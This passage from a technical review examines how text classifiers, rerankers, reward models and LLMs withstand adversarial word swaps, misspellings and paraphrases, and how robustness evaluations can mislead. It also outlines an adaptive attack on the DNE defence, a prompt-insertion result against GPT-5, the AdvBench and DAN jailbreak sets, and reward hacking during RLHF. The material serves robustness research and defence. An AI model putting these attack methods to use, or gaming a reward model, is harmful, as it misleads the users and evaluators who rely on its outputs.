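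Recalibration requires the raw scores, or probabilities with enough decimal places to recover them. Outsiders may have access to neither, but developers have their own models' raw scores, so they have no reason to skip the test.

Skipping recalibration can lead a developer to pick the worse model. Raina and colleagues varied the number of search steps in the adversarial training method that had first shown the problem. With three steps, accuracy under PWWS fell from 61.07% to 23.08% after recalibration. With seven steps, it fell from 40.06% to 31.21%. The seven-step model is therefore 8 points more robust, although it appeared 21 points less robust before recalibration.

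A robustness gain may also not be real if attacking the model directly does less damage than using texts made to attack a different model, a check that requires no recalibration. With the three-step version, PWWS reduced accuracy to 61.07% when it attacked the model directly, but texts it had made for an ordinary DeBERTa reduced accuracy to 50.00%. The same pattern appeared with TextFooler and with DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. Testing with such texts does not replace recalibration, which reduced accuracy much further.

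Adversarial training doesn't always create this illusion. Without gradient normalisation, recalibration changed the accuracy of PGD, FreeLB and ASCC under TextFooler by at most 0.03 points, so their robustness passes this check. The gains over ordinary training were small, though, at 2.1 points for PGD and 1.7 for FreeLB, and ASCC was 2.7 points worse.

Calibration doesn't expose every kind of masking either. On AG News, AdvFooler's confidence differed from its accuracy by 2.3% on average, compared with 3.9% for an undefended BERT. Its scores are unreliable from one query to the next but reasonable on average.

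### Training at a high temperature

Using a high temperature during training has a different effect from changing it afterwards. At T = 200, a gap of 4 between two raw scores gives a confidence of 50.5%, compared with 98.2% at T = 1. Reaching 98.2% at T = 200 would require a gap of 800, so training keeps pushing the scores apart long after those of an ordinary model would have levelled off.

Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa this way, with gradient normalisation to protect clean accuracy, and recalibrated every model before the attack.

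| Training | Clean, T = 1 | Clean, T = 200 | TextFooler, T = 1 | TextFooler, T = 200 | PWWS, T = 1 | PWWS, T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.56% | 87.55% | 18.79% | 26.83% | 21.36% | 31.49% |
| PGD | 88.59% | 87.77% | 17.73% | 24.55% | 25.20% | 31.46% |
| FreeLB | 88.74% | 88.02% | 19.51% | 25.17% | 24.55% | 29.96% |
| ASCC | 87.77% | 86.36% | 15.13% | 27.36% | 23.50% | 30.93% |

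Ordinary training gains 8 points under TextFooler and 10 under PWWS, with a loss of one point of clean accuracy. The gain seems real, since recalibration doesn't remove it. Adversarial training adds no clear further gain, because at the high temperature the four methods are within 3 points of each other under TextFooler, and the result for ordinary training alone varied by 4.57 points between runs.

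Raina and colleagues suggest that the wider gap between scores makes it harder for a swap to change the answer. The gap alone can't be the reason, because multiplying all the scores by 200 would widen it just as much but would also multiply the effect of every swap, leaving all the labels the same. The network must also be learning something different, perhaps because it never stops learning from easy texts. The researchers leave a rigorous explanation to later work.

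Temperature scaling performed best in Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark, where it added 35 points for BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler. In the results above, a closely related method gained only 8 points when tested after recalibration. The models and datasets differ, but the smaller gain suggests that a good part of the 35 points may come from hiding the model's scores from the attack.

### TextGrad chooses positions and words together

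A greedy attack can miss a word that seems unimportant when deleted but has a very damaging substitute, or two swaps that work only in combination. TextGrad treats the whole attack as a single optimisation problem. For each position i, a weight zᵢ between 0 and 1 stands for the chance of changing that word. For each candidate j at that position, a weight uᵢⱼ stands for the chance of choosing it. The attack looks for weights that minimise

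max(s_y − (highest score of any other class), 0) + a penalty for awkward text,

where s_y is the raw score of the model's original answer. The zᵢ may add up to at most k, the number of words the attacker may change, and the uᵢⱼ for each position must add up to 1.

If "clever" has a z of 0.8 and "crafty" has a u of 0.6 among its candidates, "crafty" appears in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the texts drawn from these weights. Hou and colleagues repeat three steps 20 times:

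1. Draw 20 texts according to the current weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective for each text and average the 20 gradients.
3. Move the weights along the averaged gradient, and project them back to values that satisfy the limits.

TextGrad then draws 20 final texts and keeps the most fluent one that fools the model. If none of them fools it, TextGrad restarts from different weights, up to ten times.

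The first part of the objective reaches zero as soon as the model changes its answer, and the search can then optimize for fluency. This part uses raw scores instead of probabilities, so extreme model confidence weakens the gradient signal much less, especially as the attack rescales each gradient to a fixed length.

Hou and colleagues also ran a greedy search over the same candidates. Against an ordinary BERT on SST-2, the greedy search succeeded 87.79% of the time and TextGrad 93.51%. Without restarts, TextGrad succeeded 90.27% of the time, so restarts account for about half of its lead over the greedy search.

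Its advantage matters more for defended models. The next table gives BERT's accuracy on SST-2 after different kinds of training, including one that adds the TRADES penalty on differing predictions.

| Training | Clean | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.14% | 6.04% | 15.98% | 12.63% | 12.47% |
| PGD | 92.31% | 10.15% | 23.72% | 12.52% | 15.49% |
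| FreeLB | 93.52% | 7.30% | 26.19% | 14.66% | 18.84% |
| ASCC | 87.94% | 7.02% | 14.55% | 14.66% | 14.55% |
| On TextFooler's examples | 88.16% | 16.03% | 49.70% | 20.81% | 19.82% |
| On TextGrad's examples | 80.40% | 50.58% | 33.94% | 27.62% | 41.13% |
| On TextGrad's examples, with TRADES | 81.49% | 55.91% | 35.53% | 32.02% | 39.43% |

A stronger attack lowers every model's accuracy, so the useful comparison is with the undefended model under the same attack. FreeLB is 10.2 points more accurate than ordinary training under TextFooler but only 1.3 points more accurate under TextGrad, the stronger attack, so most of its advantage is specific to TextFooler.

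This result is weaker evidence about FreeLB++. Hou and colleagues removed the norm bound, as FreeLB++ does, but took only two steps of length 0.1, whereas FreeLB++ worked best on AG News with thirty steps. Moon and colleagues left FreeLB++ out of their comparison because of a reported problem reproducing it. FreeLB++, which ranked first in the 2021 benchmark, has therefore still not been tested under a strong gradient-based attack.

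Testing against one strong attack isn't enough to show that a defence is robust. On SST-2, the gradient-based attack from Guo and colleagues succeeded against ASCC only 27.71% of the time, so ASCC would have looked robust if that were the only test, but TextGrad succeeded 92.00% of the time. On RTE, the attack from Guo and colleagues succeeded more often than TextGrad against two of the six defences, though it has no firm cap on the number of words it changes.

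### Do TextGrad's texts keep their meaning?

TextGrad takes its candidates from a masked language model, which can produce substitutes that change a sentence's meaning. Hou and colleagues filter out antonyms listed in WordNet, but some meaning-changing substitutes remain. They asked four people to label altered versions of 100 SST-2 sentences. The labels matched the original sentiment in only 43.5% of cases for TextGrad and 39.75% for BAE, below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. In more than half the cases, the reader agreed with the classifier's supposedly wrong answer.

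This weakens the absolute figures more than the comparison. TextGrad successfully attacked 86.2% of texts with FreeLB and 87.1% with ordinary training. If 43.5% of those adversarial examples are fair, accuracy on fair examples would be about 56% for FreeLB and 55% for ordinary training, so FreeLB's advantage would still be tiny. Both estimates are probably too high, since TextGrad stops once it succeeds, without looking for a fairer example.

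The objection is more serious for training, because a model trained on altered reviews with the original label learns to ignore words that reverse the sentiment. That may explain much of the 12.7-point loss of clean accuracy in the model trained on TextGrad's examples. The model does gain robustness to attacks that weren't used in its training, including 15 points under BERT-Attack and almost 29 under BAE. But both attacks also take their candidates from BERT, so part of the gain may come from ignoring changes in meaning.

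TextGrad works with any source of candidate words, so running it on a checked synonym list would separate the strength of its search from the quality of its candidates. It would also show whether training on its examples has to lower clean accuracy so much.

### An adaptive attack on the Dirichlet ensemble

None of these studies tests DNE against an attack tailored to its design. Li and colleagues ran only standard attacks against it, Raina and colleagues mention it without testing it, and Hou and colleagues did not include it among the six defences they attacked. Its published accuracies are therefore upper bounds on its robustness, and they do not show how much lower its true robustness is. Newer defences have the same gap in testing. For instance, the main result of *S-GBT* (2026) comes from the standard PSO attack.

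An adaptive attack on DNE would be fairly easy to build, because every step from the word vectors to the final answer has a usable gradient. The attacker could draw many sets of Dirichlet weights, average the gradients over them, and use the average to choose which words to replace and what to replace them with, as TextGrad does. DNE averages 16 predictions per query, so its scores are less noisy than those of a single random variant, and the attacker would need fewer repeats. The attacker could also exploit the confidence weighting. One very confident wrong prediction can outweigh 15 correct ones made with low confidence, so the attacker could look for swaps that cause very confident errors on a few blends instead of trying to cause errors on all 16.

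### A checklist for evaluators

The cheap checks come first, because a failure there makes the expensive ones pointless.

1. Train an undefended model on the same data and attack it under the same limits. Judge the defence by its lead over this model.
2. Look at the average confidence on clean and attacked texts. If it is close to 100%, or to an even split between the classes, expect hidden scores.
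3. Recalibrate in any case, confirm that the confidence has moved into a normal range, and repeat the attack. Submit the altered texts to the original model.
4. If the defence combines several predictions, let the attacker see the averaged raw scores. Then try the successful texts on the version that will be deployed.
5. If the defence is random, average repeated queries and raise the query limit to match. Resubmit each successful text several times before counting it.
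6. Increase the number of queries, search steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. Keep the limits on meaning and changed words fixed, since loosening those changes the task.
7. Add an attack of a different kind from those used in training, preferably a gradient-based one such as TextGrad with the same candidate words. Include altered texts made for another model. If they do more damage than the direct attack, something is hiding the signal.
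8. Write an attack for the specific defence, with full access to its parameters and its method of combining predictions.
9. Count a text as robust only if every attack fails on it. A table with one column per attack overstates robustness, because different attacks break different texts.
10. Retrain with several random seeds. In one setting that Raina and colleagues tested, accuracy under PWWS averaged 50.59% and varied by 21.23 points between runs. After recalibration it was 28.08% and varied by 2.05.
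11. Ask people to label a sample of the successful texts without showing them the originals, and report how many keep the original label.

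## Other kinds of edits and large language models

An attacker who can't fool a classifier with synonyms can still misspell words, insert new ones, change their order or rewrite the whole text. The target may also be a large language model instead of a BERT-sized classifier. Training against synonym swaps helps somewhat in a few of these cases, but it can make a model ignore words that matter.

### Why training on synonyms covers few other edits

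DNE and ASCC train a model to classify a text correctly anywhere inside the hulls around its words, but most other edits fall outside those hulls. BERT splits words that aren't in its vocabulary into pieces, so "charming" may take up one position in its input and the misspelling "charmnig" three, which moves every later word two places along. Blending synonyms doesn't move later words, and neither does adversarial fine-tuning, which changes the vectors at existing positions but can't add positions. Inserting a word also moves every word after it.

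Swapping two neighbouring words keeps the text the same length but replaces the vector at each position with an unrelated one. If the two vectors are a distance d apart, the total change has length d√2, which may be beyond the range that adversarial fine-tuning searches. A paraphrase can combine all these changes.

Some protection can still carry over to other kinds of edits. A flatter loss limits the damage from any small change to the vectors, whatever caused it, and a model that doesn't depend on one decisive word is less affected if someone misspells that word.

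### Misspellings and paraphrases

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) tested whether defending a model against word swaps also protects it against misspellings, and vice versa. Its attack, Charmer, searches for the single-character insertion, deletion or replacement that raises the loss most, and repeats this until the model's answer changes. The researchers trained BERT on SST-2 with either TextGrad's word swaps or Charmer's character edits. The table shows how often each attack then succeeded.

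| Training | Clean accuracy | One-character edit | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| On word swaps | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| On character edits | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |

Training on one kind of edit helped only against that kind. The paper concludes that training on word swaps makes a model more vulnerable to misspellings, but the 3.3-point rise is smaller than the 4.9-point standard deviation between training runs.

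Defences against misspellings are also less reliable when the usual limits on attacks are lifted. These limits protect short words and the first and last letters of words, and allow only lowercase English letters and one edit per word. With a trained spelling corrector in front of BERT, Charmer succeeded 70.3% of the time under the limits and every time without them, with an average of 1.3 edits per text. Another defence, which gives similar spellings the same code, reduced the success rate to 1.0% under the limits, but lifting only the limit on first letters raised it to 88.9%.

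Training on several kinds of edit gives broader but uneven protection. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, applied adversarial training to five BERT-type models that classify the sentiment of Arabic tweets. Accuracy under attack rose by an average of 19 points for word substitutions, but only 11 for both inserted vowel marks and lookalike letters. One model, AraBERT, still correctly classified only 21% of tweets with lookalike letters. Adversarial training took 25% to 40% longer than ordinary training and reduced accuracy on unaltered tweets by one or two points.

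The largest average gain, 40 points, was for paraphrases, but this test is questionable because the paraphrases may often have lost or reversed the original sentiment. They came from a model built for summarising. Before the training, the five classifiers labelled only 11% to 28% of the paraphrased tweets correctly, although guessing between two labels would give about 50%. The attack hadn't tailored the paraphrases to any classifier's weaknesses, since all five received the same ones.

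For some tasks, knowing the attack isn't enough to defend against it. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition to detect machine-written text, entrants had access to the code that generated the attacks. Their detectors worked well against inserted spaces and deleted articles, but scored only 49.2% on lookalike characters, 60.6% on paraphrases and 61.3% on synonym swaps. Cleaning up the text first can partly deal with lookalike characters. Synonyms are harder because word choice is part of the evidence that a machine wrote the text, so a detector can't simply learn to ignore it.

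### Ignoring changes that matter

A model can also become too stable. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested this by replacing one word with an antonym, which should usually change the correct label. The attack succeeds if the model keeps its old answer. They used MNLI, a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference, and left out pairs labelled "neutral" because an antonym often doesn't change that label. The table shows attack success rates.

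| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced | 26.7% | 35.5% | 27.3% | 38.7% |

SAFER's training on random synonyms gives the best protection against synonym swaps, but makes both BERT and RoBERTa more likely to overlook an antonym. Measuring clean accuracy alone would hardly have revealed this, since it fell by only 0.2 points for BERT and 1.6 for RoBERTa.

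The synonym lists may partly explain this. Chen and colleagues took them from ordinary GloVe vectors, so SAFER may have trained the models to treat some opposites as the same word. A2T, which limits its swaps more strictly, barely changed the antonym results. The antonym figures are also somewhat too high for every model, because some antonyms don't affect the relation between the two sentences.

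The balanced method adds a penalty to the training loss,

a × d(x, x_syn) + b × max(0, m − d(x, x_ant)),

where d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, and a and b are weights. The first term pulls a text and its synonym version together. The second pushes the antonym version away until it is at least a distance m from the original. This cuts antonym errors by more than a third for BERT, but gives up much of SAFER's protection against synonyms. Anyone who trains a classifier on synonyms should run an antonym test too, particularly if a single word such as "not" or "never" can decide the label.

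### Large language models without a defence

Larger models are also vulnerable to word substitution. In the Charmer study, TextFooler succeeded against Llama 2-Chat 7B on 85.8% of SST-2 sentences, compared with 95.2% for BERT. On RTE, it succeeded more often against Llama 2-Chat 7B (86.4%) than against BERT (79.6%).

More recently, *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* tested Llama 3 8B on FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to verify. Without a defence, the model's accuracy fell from 51.8% on clean text to 35.0% under TextFooler and 20.4% under PWWS. Misspellings did more damage, reducing accuracy to 11.7% under character edits alone and 2.4% under TextBugger, which combines character edits with word swaps.

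Stronger language models aren't necessarily more robust. *ZeroGAR* (2026) attacked the texts attached to items in a network. Models classify these items using the texts, the links between items, or both. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B lost over 22% of their accuracy, while the older Vicuna 7B lost 16%. Models that made more use of the links lost 8%. The researchers suggest that models that understand text better also rely on it more. Developers can make a classifier harder to fool with wording alone by using other evidence as well, such as an account's history.

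Prompting a model instead of fine-tuning it doesn't remove the weakness either. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) used a language model to rewrite FEVER claims in more persuasive wording. When Llama 3 8B was given the relevant evidence along with the claim, the rewriting cut the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 90.3% to 76.1% and the prompted model's from 89.3% to 77.1%. A stronger version of the attack reduced both to about 15% or less.

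An attacker can also insert text that an instruction-following language model treats as an instruction. BERT does not have this weakness, and training on synonyms does not address it because it does not teach a model which parts of its input to treat as instructions. In *Semantics as a Shield* (2025), such an insertion reduced GPT-5's accuracy at classifying sentiment from 93.0% to 47.5%, while the older GPT-4o's fell only from 90.5% to 85.0%.

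These tests cover small open models and OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. They don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 withstand word substitution.

### A hybrid defence for Llama 3 8B

In the June 2026 paper that tested Llama 3 8B, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues combined three defences. The first withholds the answer if the model's probabilities for its first output token are too evenly spread, as measured by entropy. The second fine-tunes the model to state whether it is sure of its answer. The third is PURE, Wang and colleagues' method of removing the dominant direction from a text's vectors. Three of the June paper's four authors had also worked on PURE.

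A small network then chooses which of the three defended models classifies each text, using 31 features such as the entropy, the confidence score and how much PURE changed the vectors.

The tests used FEVER and three question-answering datasets, with TextFooler, TextBugger, PWWS and character edits from the TextAttack toolkit. FreeLB served as a baseline, with three search steps and its original norm bounds. The table shows accuracy under attack. The last column is the hybrid's accuracy on the texts it answered, multiplied by the share of texts it answered.

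| Dataset | No defence | FreeLB | PURE alone | Hybrid, answered texts only | Texts the hybrid refused | Hybrid, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 24.5% | 67.3% | 76.3% | 89.4% | 81.1% | 16.9% |
| HotpotQA | 51.0% | 43.8% | 76.3% | 79.9% | 90.0% | 8.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 48.0% | 22.1% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 86.5% | 11.8% |
| Social IQa | 40.6% | 65.0% | 75.5% | 94.1% | 96.8% | 3.0% |

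The headline accuracies count only the texts that the hybrid answered. When all texts are counted, it answers fewer attacked texts correctly than a model with no defence. If every text needs an automatic answer, PURE alone is far better. The hybrid could be useful if people check the refused texts, because it refuses 81% to 97% of attacked texts but only 0.1% to 22% of unaltered ones.

However, the hybrid may not detect attacks this well in practice. One of its 31 features is the "semantic shift between original and perturbed inputs", but a deployed system never sees the original of an altered text. In a test, this feature would be zero for every unaltered text, so the network could detect attacks by checking whether the feature is above zero. The appendix that lists the features gives no way to compute this one without the original. Anyone who wants to use the method should repeat the test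 without this feature.

The reported attack success rates are also hard to interpret. For the hybrid, the attack success and refusal rates add up to between 94% and 101%, so almost every attack it answered seems to have been counted as a success, even if the answer was right. The undefended model is an odd baseline, because its accuracy on HotpotQA was higher under attack (51.0%) than on clean questions (44.0%). On FEVER, it scored 51.8%, while a prompted Llama 3 8B that saw only the claims scored 75.3% in the persuasion study, although the two studies may have used different labels.

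The entropy check is probably weakest against misspellings. Average entropy rose by 0.55 under TextFooler but only 0.12 under character edits, even though character edits reduced the undefended model's accuracy much further. Abouzaid and colleagues leave attacks designed for the whole system to future work.

They report that the hybrid refused 97.3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 85.7% of the prompts in DAN, a collection of attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules. Since both sets contain only attacks, a system that refused everything would score 100%.

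### Search engines and reward models

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that give a text a score instead of a label. Retrievers find passages for a search query, rerankers order them, and reward models rate a chatbot's answers during its training. An attack on such a model has a clear aim, to make an irrelevant passage or a worse answer score highest.

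Attacks could make up to 512 edits per text. "Simple edits" in the table below are misspellings and the deletion, duplication or reordering of words. For "word swaps", a masked language model proposes candidate replacements. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the average number of edits, counting failed attacks as 512. For inserted sentences, an attack succeeds if adding an unrelated sentence to a good text raises its score.

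| Training | Reranker, simple edits | Reranker, word swaps | Reranker, inserted sentence | Reward model, simple edits | Reward model, word swaps | Reward model, inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% (122) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% | 93.3% (98) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Changed word vectors (PGD) | 91.1% (168) | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% | 89.0% (148) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Swaps chosen by gradient | 85.2% (202) | 91.4% (111) | 21.8% | 73.7% (226) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
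| Simple edits | 75.6% (270) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% | 67.0% (256) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% (112) | 95.9% (83) | 0.20% | 85.0% (163) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Combined | 80.8% (273) | 92.4% (116) | 0.32% | 62.7% (276) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

With so many edits available, most attacks succeed eventually, so the number of edits an attack needs is a more useful measure than its success rate. Training on changed word vectors helps modestly against misspellings and reordered words, but hardly at all against inserted sentences. PGD took only one search step per update here, so a longer search might do better. Training on simple edits, which needs no gradients to make its examples, protected more than PGD against every kind of edit in the table except sentences inserted into the reranker's passages.

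Defending against inserted text requires separate training, which reduces the reranker's failures from 21.1% to 0.20%. The combined method, which uses all four kinds of training, gives the broadest protection without making the models much worse at their normal task. The reranker's average score on standard search tests rose from 61.5 to 62.4, while the reward model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

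Robust reward models are also useful for training chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. It may learn answers that get high ratings without being good, which is called reward hacking. Training can therefore exploit the reward model's weaknesses even without an attacker.

Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots from Llama 3.1 8B with either an ordinary or a robust reward model, and used another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to compare their answers. With the stronger of two penalties on drifting from the starting model, the chatbot trained with a robust reward model won 46.1% of comparisons and lost 39.9%. With the weaker penalty, it won 46.3% and lost 42.6%. Both gains are small but statistically significant, and the chatbots trained with robust reward models also drifted less. A more heavily trained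 reward model had a higher loss than the ordinary one on clean validation data but still produced a better chatbot, so the improvement seems to come from robustness rather than greater accuracy on ordinary answers.

### Hiding words to protect search rankings

*RobustMask* (December 2025) applies RanMASK's random masking to search. It scores many masked copies of each passage for relevance to the query and ranks passages by their average scores. The aim is to stop an attacker from moving a passage into the top ten by changing a few words.

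Masking hardly affects the ranking of unaltered passages. On MS MARCO, a large set of search queries and passages, MRR@10, a standard score that rewards placing a relevant passage near the top, fell from 34.3 to 34.1 with 60% of the words masked. CertDR, an earlier certified method based on random synonyms, scored 31.9.

The next table gives the share of attacks that pushed a passage into the top ten on a smaller test set. (The paper labels these figures as defence success, but its text treats them as attack success.)

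| Defence | Keyword stuffing | Word substitution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 78.6% |
| Adversarial training on word vectors | 73.8% | 38.1% |
| 60% of words hidden | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 90% of words hidden | 11.9% | 23.8% |

Training on word vectors does almost as well as 60% masking when the attacker substitutes words, but much worse when the attacker inserts words from the query. The percentages are consistent with about 42 queries, so the difference between 38.1% and 33.3% amounts to two queries.

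RobustMask's certificate contains a serious error. Let Δ be the share of masked copies that show at least one changed word, and β the average score of those copies. An attack can then raise a passage's average score by at most βΔ. The paper's theorem multiplies this bound by α, the probability of drawing one particular set of words to hide, but Δ already accounts for that probability.

A two-word passage shows that the theorem is false. Suppose each copy hides one of the two words, and the ranker gives a score of 1 if the attacker's word is visible and 0 otherwise. The attack raises the average score from 0 to 0.5, but with α = ½, β = 1 and Δ = ½, the theorem allows a rise of only 0.25.

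The extra factor matters even more for longer passages. The average MS MARCO passage has 58 words. With 30% of them hidden, α is less than one in 100 trillion, so the formula would certify almost any ranking, even if the attacker replaced every word. The published algorithm uses the same formula, so the paper has no valid proof for its claim to certify over 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to 30% of their words. With the correct limit and 90% of the words hidden, changing 30% of the words could raise a 58-word passage's average score by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring passages in a ranking will rarely have scores that far apart.

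### Changed word vectors in generative models

Researchers have also adapted training on changed word vectors to models that write text, mainly to stop them from complying with harmful requests. During training, a search changes the vectors of a request to make the model more likely to comply, and the model learns to refuse anyway. In their review, Tamber and colleagues report that this training often protects against several families of attack but makes the model somewhat less useful. MixAT, a 2025 method, combines it with training on paraphrased requests, which adds protection but often also makes the model less useful.

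### Obstacles that money can solve, and others

Computation is a practical obstacle, because each search step takes far more of it with eight billion parameters than with BERT's 110 million. Abouzaid and colleagues fine-tuned only 0.1% of Llama's parameters, which saves memory, but every step still passes through the whole network.

Splitting words into pieces also causes a practical problem, because a word and its substitute may have different numbers of pieces. A developer can restrict swaps to words with the same number of pieces, or train on swaps of single pieces instead of whole words. For misspellings and insertions, training on altered text is simpler than extending the hull, because the model processes the new pieces as it would in use.

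Customers who use a model through a company's online interface usually can't change its word vectors or compute gradients, so they can't use DNE, ASCC or adversarial fine-tuning, though the company can. Customers can still clean up unusual characters before submitting a text, or submit several masked copies and count the predictions as votes, as CluCERT does, but they pay for each extra copy.

A fixed distance can't separate harmless changes to a text from important ones, because replacing one word can reverse the text's meaning while a complete paraphrase preserves it. More computing power doesn't solve this mismatch between distance and meaning.

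Robustness is also harder to define for open-ended text generation. A classifier has a right label and a ranker has a right order, so a test can establish whether an attack succeeded. For a chatbot, the range of undesirable answers is practically unlimited, as Tamber and colleagues point out. Proving that a chatbot is robust to word substitution therefore first requires defining which changes in its answers count as failures.
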